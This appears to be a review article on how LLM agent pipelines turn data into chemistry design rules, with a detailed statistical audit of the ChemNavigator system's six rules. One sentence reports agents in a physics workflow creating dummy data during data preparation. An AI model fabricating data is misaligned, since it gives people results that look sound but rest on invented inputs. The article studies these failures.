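# Reliability of LLM agent pipelines that turn data summaries into hypotheses and design rules

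## What the pipelines do and what a design rule claims

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a large amount of text to generate text. An LLM agent is an LLM with tools that let it write and run code, query a database and act on the results. Several research groups now chain agents into pipelines that turn a dataset into advice. One agent computes statistics, another proposes an explanation, another tests it, and the last writes a design rule, which is an instruction such as "add a carbonyl group to lower the band gap". (A carbonyl group is a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen atom. The band gap is the energy between a material's highest filled electron level and its lowest empty one, and it governs which light the material can absorb.) Most published examples come from chemistry, materials science and general data analysis. A rule from these pipelines can read just as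 well when the data behind it are weak or an early agent got something wrong.

### The stages

The systems differ in how many agents they have and what they call them, but the flow is roughly this:

1. Raw data: a table with a row for each molecule, device or patient, and columns for its features and measured properties.
2. Data summary: an early agent reads the table and passes on means, group differences and correlations, usually with a sentence or two of interpretation.
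3. Hypothesis: an agent reads the summary, adds whatever the model absorbed about the field in training, and passes on a statement, often with a proposed mechanism.
4. Test: an agent reads the hypothesis, collects or calculates data that bear on it, and passes on a verdict with some statistics.
5. Design rule: an agent reads the verdict and turns it into an instruction.
6. Confidence label: the same agent, or a fixed threshold in the code, attaches a word or number for how likely the rule is to be right.

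*ChemNavigator* (Peivaste, Makradi and Belouettar, 2026) describes a pipeline of this kind for organic photocatalysts, carbon-based molecules that use light to make hydrogen from water. One agent summarises calculated properties across 130 structural features and proposes hypotheses. A second writes new molecules to test them, and two more build the structures and run the quantum chemistry. A "Knowledge Curator" records a rule once the confirmation rate passes 70% with a statistically significant effect.

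Pipelines divide the work differently. *PeroMAS* (2026), a system for perovskite materials, has a Miner that extracts knowledge from papers, a Designer, an Emulator that predicts properties and an Analyst that diagnoses shortfalls. In *From Natural Language to Materials Discovery* (2026), the summary stage uses literature and databases to set a numeric cut-off, a Debye temperature above 800 K (a quantity that tends to be high in stiff, light crystals), which then guides the whole search. Many pipelines also run in a loop, so the conclusion of one cycle becomes part of the evidence for the next. ChemReasoner, a catalyst system covered in the survey *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), feeds the results of atomistic simulations back into its next round of hypotheses.

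### What reaches the next agent

A model can only take in so much text at once, and long inputs cost money, so agents pass each other summaries. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a general-purpose system that runs up to ten analysis and literature tasks per cycle, writes summaries of the outputs into a shared store, and queries that store to choose the next cycle's tasks. The tasks chosen for the fifth cycle therefore depend on what the summaries from the first four contain.

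In the mathematical model of multi-agent systems in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a handoff causes no loss when the summary is *sufficient*, meaning roughly that it keeps everything in the original that is relevant to the next step. Whether a summary is sufficient depends on the question. Two group means and two group sizes are enough to report a difference, but not to find out that the molecules with the carbonyl group also have more rings, or that two extreme values produce most of the gap.

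Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured the loss directly in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. One agent played eight rounds and kept its full history; in the comparison, eight agents played one round each and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain, losing between 19% and 48% of the benefit of the full history. The length limit explained less of the loss, since a human-designed note of the same length contained all the rules. Most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. When the writer could consult the full record instead, notes of the same length recovered 70% to 82% of the loss on the worlds where it was largest. These worlds are puzzle games, not datasets, so the percentages won't carry over to the pipelines. But the structure is the same, because a rule written from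 a verdict on a hypothesis drawn from a summary is also a summary of a summary.

Summaries also lose some kinds of content more than others. *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) studied a different problem, privacy, by having models compress conversations for a second agent that could not see the original. It scored the plain facts separately from the phrases that limited the use of those facts. Under a 25-word cap, the summaries dropped none of the facts entirely but lost between 25% and 39% of the limiting phrases, depending on the model. Those phrases included restrictions on who may be told as well as hedges such as "probably" and "not confirmed", so the figure is not a loss rate for hedges alone.

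Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, studied hedges more directly, using constructed scenarios with the memory software that agents use between sessions. The software rewrote casual, hedged remarks as flat, dated assertions, and the agents then acted on them as verified facts. The outcome depended on the phrasing, and the source made no difference. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) names the general pattern, in which an agent has to commit to something so that the next agent can work on it, but passes on the commitment without the uncertainty behind it. Attaching a numerical score is of limited help because, as *LProp* (2026) points out, a score of 0.6 does not show which alternatives the first agent was considering, and a later agent would need those to revise the decision.

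Some pipelines keep records that allow results to be traced back to their sources. ChemNavigator stores every calculation in a common database, and Kosmos links each statement in its reports to the code or paper behind it. Later agents can use these records to check earlier work, but they do not necessarily do so.

### Four kinds of claim

A finding tends to be worded more strongly as it moves through the pipeline's stages, and each stronger wording needs evidence that the previous one did not. In an invented example, a dataset contains 80 molecules, some of which carry a chemical group X.

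| Kind of claim | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the sample | Among these 80 molecules, those with X have a mean band gap 0.4 eV lower. | Correct data and correct arithmetic |
| Association in a population | Molecules of this class with X tend to have lower band gaps. | A sample that represents the class, and a test that allows for chance and for the number of comparisons |
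| Causal or mechanistic claim | Adding X lowers the band gap, because X draws electrons away from the ring. | An intervention, or a comparison that rules out other differences; for the "because", evidence on the intermediate step |
| Instruction to act | Add X to lower the band gap. | The causal claim, plus an effect big enough to matter, a range in which it holds, and tolerable side effects |

A design rule is an instruction, and the instruction has the most requirements of any sentence in the table. Anyone who follows a design rule relies on every requirement in the column being met.

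Kosmos has produced real examples of each. In a dataset on perovskite solar cells, it found that current fell linearly as solvent vapour rose, across 23 working devices. This finding describes a sample, and it extends to a population only if other devices behave the same way. In a genetics dataset, Kosmos concluded that higher blood levels of a protein called SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart muscle. This claim is causal and rests on Mendelian randomisation, which uses the random shuffling of genes at conception in place of an experiment. Researchers who ran the analysis themselves got nearly the same effect. The same run proposed a mechanism in which a genetic variant disrupts a particular binding site, but current databases predict no such site at that position. The solar-cell run also produced something close to a design rule, that absolute humidity should stay below about 60 g/m³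 during heating because devices fail above that level. Mitchener and colleagues limit this guideline to the apparatus that produced the data. Without that limit, it would be an overinterpretation, a claim broader than its analysis supports.

They also asked outside scientists to check 102 statements from three Kosmos reports. The scientists could reproduce 85.5% of the statements from data analysis and confirm 82.1% of those from the literature, but only 57.9% of those that interpreted the two together. The percentages fit 47 of 55, 23 of 28 and 11 of 19, so the last is a rough estimate because the sample is so small. Still, the share confirmed falls when a pipeline moves from reporting to drawing conclusions, as one would expect.

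### The statistics behind a verdict

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if there were no real effect. Suppose four of eight molecules have group X, and those four have the lowest band gaps. If X had no effect, each of the 70 possible sets of four molecules would be equally likely to have the lowest gaps, so the p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014 (counting only differences in that direction). The p-value is not the probability that X has no effect, which also depends on how plausible the effect was beforehand.

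*Cohen's d* measures the size of a difference in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{s}$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the group means and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation, which is the square root of the average of the two group variances (squared standard deviations), each weighted by its group size minus one. With means of 2.6 and 3.0 eV and a standard deviation of 0.5 eV in both groups, d is −0.8, "large" by the usual convention. The p-value depends on group size as well as d. A d of 0.2 gives a p-value of about 0.5 with 20 molecules in each group and below 0.0001 with 1,000 in each, so a very small p-value may come from an effect too small to be useful for design.

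A *false positive* is a test result that indicates an effect where none exists. If a pipeline tests 130 features unrelated to the band gap and counts every p < 0.05 as a finding, it will produce 6.5 false positives on average. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni* threshold, which is the permitted error rate α divided by the number of tests m. For 130 tests at α = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.00038, and it keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. In the genetics run, Kosmos used a Bonferroni threshold of 3.52 × 10⁻⁵, which corresponds to about 1,420 tests at α = 0.05.

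With many tests, Bonferroni misses real effects. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* rule allows some false positives but limits their expected share among the findings. This guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of dependence. The rule sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most kα/m, and accepts the k smallest. For example, with α = 0.05 and p-values of 0.003, 0.022, 0.028, 0.20 and 0.60, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third p-value is the last one under its threshold, so k = 3 and the rule accepts the first three, even though the second is above its own threshold. Bonferroni would accept only the first.

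Both corrections need an accurate count of m. *Held-out data* protect in a different way. If a pipeline screens 130 features on 150 molecules and picks the one with the largest difference, that difference is probably inflated, because the screening favours features whose difference is large by chance as well as important ones. Measuring the difference again on fifty more molecules that played no part in the choice gives a fair second estimate. If the pipeline then adjusts its rule to fit those fifty, they are no longer held out.

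*Calibration* is how closely an agent's confidence labels match the share of its rules that prove right. If an agent marks twenty rules "90% confident", the label matches the results if eighteen prove right, but the agent is overconfident if only twelve do. Measuring calibration properly takes many rules with known outcomes.

### How errors add up

Suppose the summary, the hypothesis, the test and the rule are each right 90% of the time, independently. Then the whole chain is right with probability

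$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

or about two times in three. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general form: with accuracy p per step, t steps succeed with probability $p^t$. At 90% per stage the chain falls below even odds at the seventh stage. To be right 90% of the time after four stages, each stage would have to be right about 97.4% of the time.

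This assumes that all steps are equally accurate, that errors are independent, and that no later step corrects an earlier one. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for illustration, and none of them holds in real pipelines.

Accuracy differs between stages. *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (2025) counted failures in a three-stage physics workflow. Data preparation had the most, with 93 failures in 219 trials. In 15 of those, the agent had created dummy data.

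Later stages also depend on the output of earlier ones. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) had language models prepare survey data, then ran the same simple regressions on the correct dataset and on the datasets from the best and worst models. The best model's data gave the correct coefficients. The worst model's scripts ran without warnings and its tables looked fine, but a recoding error changed the estimated association between being in paid work at 19 and income at 32 from −£38.64 to +£10.60, even though the regression step itself was sound. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, call such cases silent failures, and note that when error messages do appear, they are often far from the step that caused the problem.

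A model's earlier mistakes can also cause later ones. Sinha and colleagues gave models a long addition task and planted errors in the record of their earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did on later turns. Models that reason at length before answering were largely immune, so this effect may matter less in newer pipelines. Reasoning at length does not protect against a wrong number in the input, because the model will still use it.

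If each of four stages is right 90% of the time, the chain's accuracy can lie anywhere between 60%, if the errors never coincide, and 90%, if they always do. At the upper end, all the stages go wrong together, as they might if the same model ran each one with the same blind spot. Agreement between stages would then not help a user distinguish right results from wrong ones. A later stage that goes back to the data and catches errors could raise accuracy above 90%. The 66% figure, which assumes independent errors, therefore illustrates how individually reliable stages can make a mediocre pipeline, but it doesn't estimate the accuracy of any actual system.

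### Cheap hypotheses, slow tests

These problems would matter less if every rule had real-world testing before use, but such testing is getting harder, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026), an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. Agents can now produce many hypotheses with little effort, while testing them still takes laboratories, staff and time. Even an automated laboratory has to wait for cells to grow and reactions to finish. The essay concludes that the validation gap is "widening, not closing" in most disciplines. The exceptions are mathematics and computer science, where a computer can often check a proof or program outright.

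Google DeepMind has an interest in the diagnosis because it builds such agents and is investing in automated laboratories, and the essay gives examples but no measurements of the gap. Still, the basic point is hard to dispute. ChemNavigator produced 60 hypotheses in about 27 minutes of computing. Its tests were also calculations, and confirming its predictions in the laboratory would mean synthesising molecules and measuring them one by one. In one of the essay's examples, Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and the company's Co-Scientist agent picked three. Only an assay in human liver cells could show that two of the agent's picks worked and neither of his did.

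When bench time is scarce, people have to choose which rules to test, and the obvious way is to sort them by confidence label. The essay cites AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures, as a good example because it gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction. The essay lists calibration for open-ended scientific reasoning among the unsolved problems.

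## ChemNavigator: six design rules checked against the published numbers

Peivaste and colleagues report the mean, spread and size of the groups behind each of ChemNavigator's six rules, so readers can check much of the arithmetic. Four of the rules describe differences too large to be explained by chance. The other two don't meet the standards in the paper's own Methods section. The paper doesn't report separate results for any of the six rules on molecules that weren't used to find it.

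### How the run worked

The system started with 50 molecules from a library of known photocatalysts and related compounds. It then completed four independent runs of five cycles each and generated ten new molecules per cycle, for a total of 200. All the agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In each cycle, the Scientist agent described every molecule by about 130 features. These included 85 standard chemical groups from the RDKit software library, 20 patterns the researchers wrote for photocatalysts, and counts of rings, atoms and bonds. For each feature, the agent compared molecules that had it with those that lacked it on three energies computed with DFTB+, a fast, approximate quantum chemistry program. These were the highest energy level that holds electrons (the highest occupied molecular orbital, or HOMO), the lowest empty level (the lowest unoccupied molecular orbital, or LUMO), and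 the band gap between them.

A pattern had to pass two gates to become a rule:

1. If a feature showed p < 0.05 and |d| > 0.2, the agent wrote a hypothesis about it, with a proposed mechanism.
2. The Designer agent then wrote new molecules to test the hypothesis. If these newly calculated molecules showed p < 0.01 and |d| > 0.2, the hypothesis became a design rule.

Elsewhere in the Methods, the second gate is the 70% confirmation rate mentioned in the last section, with rejection below 40%. The researchers do not say what the rate counts.

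Ten molecules per cycle is a very small sample for the second gate. With five in each group, p < 0.01 requires an observed d above 2.1, which is larger than any of the six effects in the paper's main table. The looser threshold of p < 0.05 would detect a true effect of d = 0.8 only about one time in five, although the paper describes ten molecules per cycle as enough to detect medium-to-large effects. The gate could only have worked on molecules pooled over several cycles, and the paper reports no pooled counts.

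The system generated 60 hypotheses and ended with six rules. Some of the 60 may be repeats, since four runs used similar data. The paper doesn't report how many of the other 54 the system tested, rejected or left open.

### The six effects

The main table compares molecules with and without each feature, with energies in electronvolts (eV):

| Feature | Property | With feature | Without feature | Group sizes | d | p |
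|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ether linkages | HOMO | −5.15 ± 0.46 | −5.73 ± 0.48 | 46 / 102 | +1.42 | < 0.0001 |
| Carbonyl groups | Band gap | 2.54 ± 0.56 | 3.23 ± 0.71 | 60 / 88 | −1.13 | < 0.0001 |
| Halogens | HOMO | −5.89 ± 0.39 | −5.46 ± 0.47 | 31 / 117 | −0.99 | < 0.0001 |
| Amine groups | HOMO | −5.12 ± 0.45 | −5.57 ± 0.48 | 5 / 143 | +0.97 | 0.042 |
| Extended conjugation | Band gap | 2.50 ± 0.55 | 3.08 ± 0.71 | 34 / 114 | −0.92 | < 0.0001 |
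| Cyano groups | LUMO | −3.00 ± 0.55 | −2.56 ± 0.77 | 15 / 133 | −0.65 | 0.035 |

An ether linkage is an oxygen atom between two carbons, and a cyano group is a carbon triple-bonded to a nitrogen. "Extended conjugation" here means more than three aromatic rings. The proposed mechanisms are standard chemistry. Ethers and amines donate electrons, which raises the HOMO, while halogens and cyano groups pull electrons away, which lowers the energy levels. A larger ring system spreads the electrons out and narrows the gap.

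The group sizes add up to 148 in every row, although the text refers to 200 molecules throughout. Other figures also point to 148. The average of the two HOMO values in the ether row, weighted by group size, is −5.55 eV, which is exactly the mean given for all 200. The paper reports a correlation of −0.29 between ring count and band gap, with p = 0.0004. That p-value fits 148 molecules, whereas 200 would give about 0.00003. The researchers state that they analysed the complete dataset without excluding outliers, and they do not account for the other 52 molecules. The omission may be harmless, but readers can't judge that without knowing the reason for it.

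The effect sizes are also slightly off. Under the formula in the Methods, the printed means and standard deviations give an ether d of 1.22, where the table has 1.42. The other five are also smaller than printed, at 1.06, 0.95, 0.94, 0.86 and 0.59 in the table's order (ignoring signs). Four of the printed values, those for halogens, amines, conjugation and cyano groups, match a simpler formula that ignores group size. The ether value matches neither formula, probably because a standard deviation in the table is wrong. Two groups with standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.48 and means 0.58 apart would give the whole set a standard deviation of 0.54, but the paper reports 0.48. If 0.48 is right, the ether d is about 1.45. With any of these values, the ether effect is large and the order of the six effects stays the same.

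### The amine and cyano rules

The amine rule (p = 0.042) and the cyano rule (p = 0.035) pass the first gate but exceed the second gate's limit of 0.01. Peivaste and colleagues mark the amine rule as preliminary because it depends on five molecules, but they don't mark the cyano rule, and their abstract lists both among six "statistically significant" rules. A rough 95% interval for the amine rule's effect size (d) runs from about 0.1 to 1.9, so the true effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large. The Methods section describes how to compute such intervals, but the results include none.

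The p-values also seem to come from a different test than the one described. In the Methods, the researchers say they chose Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spreads, because the two groups' spreads differed. The printed p-values for these two rules instead fit Student's t-test, which assumes equal spreads. Welch's test on the printed means and spreads gives about 0.09 for amines and 0.011 for cyano groups. The amine rule would then fail even the first gate. The cyano rule would do better, though its exact p-value could fall on either side of 0.01 because the printed inputs are rounded.

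The Methods state that the researchers corrected for multiple tests with the Holm–Bonferroni procedure, which compares the smallest of m p-values with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first failure. If only the six published comparisons count, the four smallest p-values pass easily, but the fifth, 0.035, is above its threshold of 0.05/2 = 0.025 and fails. The amine rule, which has the largest p-value, therefore fails too. The published p-values can't already be corrected, because they match the uncorrected values calculated from the group means.

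Correcting for only six tests is also too lenient, because the agent screened about 130 features. For that many tests, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.0004. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg rule would accept p = 0.035 only if at least 91 of the 130 tests had p-values that low. The researchers report that 32 features had a significant link to at least one property. If they counted these before the correction, there are too few to meet the requirement of 91. If they counted them afterward, the cyano and amine rules can't be among the 32, although the researchers say that all six rules came from that list.

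The other four rules remain significant even when more tests are counted. If each feature was tested against all three energies, there were about 390 tests. With no real effects, an average of 19.5 would be false positives at the 0.05 level, and the Bonferroni threshold would be about 0.00013. Conjugation has the weakest evidence of the four, and its printed means give a p-value of about 0.00002. Chance is a poor explanation for these four differences, but a p-value can't show whether the named feature caused the difference or was merely correlated with the cause.

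### Checks on the same molecules

Peivaste and colleagues call the rules validated mainly because of two further sets of calculations. One added a simulated water environment for 50 of the molecules. The other recalculated 25 of them with B3LYP, a slower and more widely trusted method.

| Rule | Effect in main table | d in simulated water | Effect with B3LYP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ether linkages | +0.58 eV | +1.94 | +1.41 eV |
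| Carbonyl groups | −0.69 eV | −1.04 | −0.16 eV |
| Halogens | −0.43 eV | −1.03 | −0.58 eV |
| Extended conjugation | −0.58 eV | none given | tick, no number |
| Cyano groups | −0.44 eV | none given | tick, no number |
| Amine groups | +0.45 eV | none given | none given |

These are robustness checks, which repeat an analysis after changing part of the method and can show that a result was an artefact of that method. Unlike held-out tests, they use no new data. If the ether-bearing molecules in this set happen to have high HOMOs for some reason other than the ether group, recalculating the same molecules more accurately will reproduce the pattern, and detecting the problem would require new molecules.

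The two robustness checks are useful but weaker than the paper's wording suggests. The text describes all six rules as preserved at the higher level of theory, but the summary table has numbers for only three, ticks without numbers for two, and a dash for amines. The carbonyl effect keeps its direction but shrinks by more than three quarters, to −0.16 eV. If the band gaps of the 25 molecules vary as much as those in the main set, the standard error of a difference between two groups would be almost 0.3 eV, even if the groups were equal in size. The carbonyl effect is well within that error, so the B3LYP check neither confirms nor refutes the rule.

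The paper also doesn't give enough information to tell why the effect sizes changed. The main effects come from 148 molecules and the B3LYP effects from at most 25, so either the method or the choice of molecules could be responsible. Reporting the DFTB+ effects for the same molecules would resolve this. The water calculations suggest that the choice of molecules matters a good deal. Adding water moved the HOMO energies by only 0.016 eV on average, with a spread of 0.141 eV, yet the ether effect grew from 0.58 to 0.80 eV. Both subsets included all five "champion" molecules, chosen as the best examples of particular rules. The ether champion has the highest HOMO of any molecule in the study, and including such extreme cases tends to exaggerate an effect.

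Models trained on the library that supplied the 50 starting molecules have been tested on held-out data. In *Combining machine learning and high-throughput experimentation to discover photocatalytically active organic molecules*, Li, Maffettone and colleagues (2021) measured how much hydrogen each of 572 aromatic molecules produced under identical conditions. They trained models to predict which were active, then measured 96 molecules that the models had never seen, which could have proved the models wrong. The models did about as well on the new set as on the original one. The test was limited because only ten of the 96 were active and none was highly active. A model that called every molecule inactive would have been right 86 times, so accuracy means little without the breakdown of hits and misses, which Li and colleagues also published.

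ChemNavigator's Methods do describe a confirmation step. The second gate requires newly calculated molecules. The Methods also describe larger "pre-registered" experiments for carbonyls, ethers, cyano groups and conjugation. The ether experiment had an exploratory phase on existing molecules, followed by a confirmatory phase on new ones. For carbonyls, the Designer was to write matched controls of similar weight and ring count. However, the results section gives no separate numbers for the confirmation step. Its ether validation section reports the same 46 molecules, the same means and the same d of 1.42 as the main table.

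Some of those molecules were presumably new when the system tested the hypothesis. Pooling them with the molecules that suggested the hypothesis hides the results for the new ones alone. The researchers have released their code and calculation outputs, which may make it possible to separate the two groups. The system could also run a fresh test on 50 new molecules in under seven minutes, since it takes about eight seconds to design and calculate each one.

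### The interaction between ethers and carbonyls

ChemNavigator makes one claim that goes beyond textbook directions, which it presents as a practical contribution. Thirteen molecules had both an ether and a carbonyl, with a mean band gap of 2.66 eV. The paper calculates that the gap would be 1.93 eV if the two effects added up. It concludes that combining the groups brings diminishing returns and advises chemists that concentrating on one strategy may work better.

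The 1.93 appears to come from this sum, where 3.20 eV is the mean band gap of molecules with neither group:

$$3.20 - 0.58 - 0.69 = 1.93 \text{ eV}$$

The 0.69 is the carbonyl effect on the band gap, but the 0.58 is the ether effect on the HOMO. A higher HOMO narrows the gap by the same amount only if the LUMO stays where it is, and the published means imply that it didn't. There are 88 molecules without a carbonyl, and their mean gap is 3.23 eV. Of these, 55 have neither group and 33 have only an ether. The mean gap of the ether-only molecules must therefore be about

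$$\frac{88 \times 3.23 - 55 \times 3.20}{33} \approx 3.28 \text{ eV}$$

The bar for this group in the paper's figure is at 2.62 eV, which is exactly 3.20 minus 0.58, so the value appears to be calculated from the HOMO shift rather than measured.

Redoing the sum with 3.28 eV changes the conclusion. Ethers widen the gap by 0.08 eV, and carbonyls on their own narrow it by 0.69 eV (from 3.20 to 2.51). The additive prediction for molecules with both is 2.59 eV, and the observed value is 2.66 eV. The difference of 0.07 eV is half the standard error of the mean for those thirteen molecules. If the 3.20 eV baseline and the group sizes are right, the data show no sign of diminishing returns, and they show that adding an ether does not narrow the band gap.

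This is the clearest case in the paper of an error becoming advice. A calculation about one property used a number for another, and the resulting interaction became guidance for laboratories. The recommendation seems as sensible as the others because it has a plausible mechanism, in which a donor and an acceptor partly cancel each other out.

### Recall or inference

Peivaste and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are undergraduate chemistry, and they argue that this makes them a useful test. They never programmed the system with resonance theory or the other standard tools for predicting such effects. They reason that if it still finds the right answers, its methods deserve some trust on problems where nobody knows the answer. They add that four separate runs found the same main rules.

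Agreement with textbooks makes the rules more believable, but it is much weaker evidence that the system inferred them from data. Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data almost certainly contained these principles many times, so the model could reproduce them without anyone programming them in. Recall would also explain why four runs of the same model agreed.

Ordinary code computed the statistics, including the 0.58 eV ether effect, from quantum chemistry results, so the language model could not have recalled them. But the model could still have influenced the outcome, because it selected which patterns to turn into hypotheses and generated the molecules used to test them. A model that has already learned to associate ethers with a higher HOMO may attach them to molecules where they do raise it, or where the rest of the molecule has the same effect.

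The final selection matters even more. The six rules were chosen from the 32 significant features for effect size and "mechanistic interpretability", and it isn't clear whether an agent or the researchers chose them. Findings picked because they have a known explanation will agree with known chemistry. The halogen rule is the best candidate for inference from the data, because the researchers report that it came from the statistical screen and not from a prior hypothesis, but it also went through this selection.

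In their next paper, *Escaping the Hydrolysis Trap*, the same group (Peivaste, Boscher and colleagues, 2026) give much more credit to the model's existing knowledge. They describe Ara, another Gemini-based agent, which chooses building blocks for porous photocatalysts. They attribute its success to "pretrained chemical knowledge", and its instructions also listed relevant chemical principles. In a logged run, Ara first chose a water-resistant type of bond and gave the correct chemical reason before it had received any results.

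That knowledge clearly helped. Ara averaged 105 hits in 200 attempts, compared with 9 for random search. But the search space contained only 38 distinct hits, so at least 67 of the 105 were repeats. A standard optimisation method that was not allowed to repeat attempts found more distinct hits. Prior knowledge led the agent quickly to a good region and then kept it there, which is fine for a search but less reassuring for a system meant to learn something new.

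Researchers have tried several ways to separate recall from inference, and some would suit ChemNavigator. The most direct is to ask the model for the answer before showing it any data. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) describes an audit that did this, asking models for a published formula given only a short description of the problem. A formula counted as recalled if at least three of five attempts matched it. In only 9.3% of the tasks did every model recall the formula, so recall varies a lot between problems and models. For ChemNavigator, one could ask Gemini 2.5 Pro how each of the six groups shifts the HOMO, LUMO and band gap. It would be surprising if it got many of them wrong.

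Another way is to hide the variable names. *LLM-ACES* (2026), a study of agents that find equations in data, replaced meaningful names with neutral labels because many of the benchmark equations are well known and had probably appeared in the model's training data. In the same analysis, a model exactly reproduced 31 of 120 physics equations, which the researchers took as a sign of recall. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) shows how strongly names can influence predictions. Language models predicted numbers from a few examples in which the variables' usual roles had been swapped. With no examples, the score was 0.89, close to the roles that the names implied; negative scores meant that the predictions followed the swapped roles. After five examples, the score was −0.24 with the names visible and −0.86 without them. In four of the five models, names worked like a prior belief that further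 examples gradually outweighed. This suggests that recall will matter most where data are scarcest, as with the five amine molecules.

Renaming "ether" to "feature 17" and "HOMO" to "property A" in ChemNavigator would leave the p-values unchanged and test whether the agent still proposed the same hypotheses. This would test only the first half of the system, since the Designer has to know which real molecules to write.

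One can also test with problems whose answers can't be in the model's training data. *LLM Agents for Knowledge Discovery in Atomic Layer Processing* (2025) describes agents that had to work out rules the researchers had invented. *MOOSE-Chem* (2024) tested models whose training data ended in October 2023 on chemistry papers published in 2024. Peivaste and colleagues report no test of any of these kinds for ChemNavigator. The rediscovery shows that the system can produce correct chemistry, but without such a test we don't know how much the result depended on the 148 molecules.

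### From orbital energies to hydrogen

The limitations section of the ChemNavigator paper covers the chemistry well. DFTB+ energies are approximate, and the program underestimates band gaps by about 1.4 eV relative to B3LYP, so the paper recommends reading the effects as relative trends. The study was entirely computational and used a single shape for each molecule. The rules concern only electronic energies, but hydrogen production also depends on how quickly charges separate and react. The section does not discuss multiple testing, the missing molecules or recall.

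The gap between energies and hydrogen matters for the paper's main comparison, which has ChemNavigator finding six rules where Li and colleagues found one in the same library. The two groups were studying different things. Li and colleagues looked at measured hydrogen output and noticed that all but one of the most active molecules had a carbonyl attached to an aromatic ring. ChemNavigator's six rules are about calculated energies, mostly of molecules that the system wrote itself. (The ChemNavigator paper also gives the cut-off for high activity as 9 millimoles per hour, when the original is 9 micromoles.)

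Li and colleagues had calculated similar energies for their 572 molecules. None of the computed properties, alone or in pairs, correlated with hydrogen output by more than 0.1 in absolute value. Several properties did help predict activity when a model combined them, so the energies are relevant, but changing one of them does not guarantee a better photocatalyst.

Even for calculated energies, a rule may predict a single molecule poorly. With B3LYP, the halogen champion has a HOMO of −5.67 eV, which ChemNavigator describes as the expected lowering effect. With DFTB+, however, its HOMO is −4.96 eV, 0.5 eV higher than the −5.46 eV average for molecules without halogens. The molecule has two ethers attached to its rings, which would raise the HOMO.

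ChemNavigator proposes a good experiment to settle the ether rule: make two versions of phenothiazine, a ring system containing nitrogen and sulphur, one with two ether side chains and the other with two methyl groups, and measure the HOMO of each. It predicts that the ethers will raise the HOMO by 1.41 eV, give or take 0.3. That figure is the average difference between molecules with and without ethers in the B3LYP subset, and those molecules also differed in many other ways. A measured rise of 0.6 eV would fall well outside the predicted range but would almost exactly match the main table.

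## Errors in data summaries and statistical tests

Readers can tell that 52 molecules are missing from ChemNavigator's main table only because the paper reports the group sizes. The summaries that agents pass to each other often contain less detail. A typical line might be "molecules with group X have a band gap 0.4 eV lower on average, p = 0.05". From this line alone, the next agent can't tell how the earlier one treated empty cells, which rows it dropped, or whether the rows were independent. Any of these can change the difference or its p-value.

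### What a summary leaves out

Suppose a database of band gaps records a failed calculation as −1. If five of 100 entries are −1 and the others average 3.0 eV, the mean is 2.8 eV, which is a plausible band gap. Dropping the five rows corrects this, but if calculations fail more often for molecules with narrow gaps, the mean of the remaining molecules will be too high. The next agent would need to know how many rows were dropped and why.

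Unequal subgroup sizes can also make a chemical group appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose four-ring molecules average 2.5 eV and two-ring molecules 3.1 eV, whether or not they have group X. If 30 of the 40 molecules with X have four rings, but only 10 of the 40 without X do, and the rest have two, the means are 2.65 eV with X and 2.95 eV without it. The summary would show a difference of 0.3 eV even though X has no effect.

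Agents with access to the raw table can miss such problems too. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, took clean tables and planted one type of error at a time, in at most 10% of the rows. They wrote code for the correct answer to each of 53 questions, so they could score the models exactly. The instructions told the models to watch for all five types of error, and the models could run Python. These are the percentages of correct answers for two of the strongest:

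| Table | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 84.9 |
| Missing values | 50.9 | 73.6 |
| Placeholders and other bad values | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| Outliers | 83.3 | 64.6 |
| Inconsistent formatting | 79.2 | 73.6 |
| Columns that contradict each other | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Code helped with the calculations, but it also let models apply a standard routine, such as deleting every incomplete row, without identifying what was wrong with the data. o4-mini solved 67.6% of the tasks where deleting rows was the right response, but only 44.8% of those where it should have worked out the correct value from other cells. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may well do better on the same tables.

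### When 200 molecules count as 54

Dependence between rows is harder to spot because every row can be correct. Agents often generate candidates in batches, as ChemNavigator did with ten molecules per cycle. Molecules designed to test the same hypothesis may share a core structure and so have similar band gaps. The tenth molecule in a batch then adds less information than a molecule chosen independently.

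The size of the problem depends on the within-batch correlation, ρ. At ρ = 0, two molecules from the same batch are no more alike than two from different batches, and at ρ = 1 they are identical in the property measured. Take N molecules in batches of n, each with variance σ². In the variance of the mean, each molecule contributes its own σ² plus a covariance of ρσ² with each of the n − 1 others in its batch:

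$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,[1 + (n-1)\rho]$$

The term in brackets is the *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes from the survey statistician Kish. For 200 molecules in batches of 10 with ρ = 0.3, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The effective sample size is therefore

$$\frac{200}{3.7} \approx 54$$

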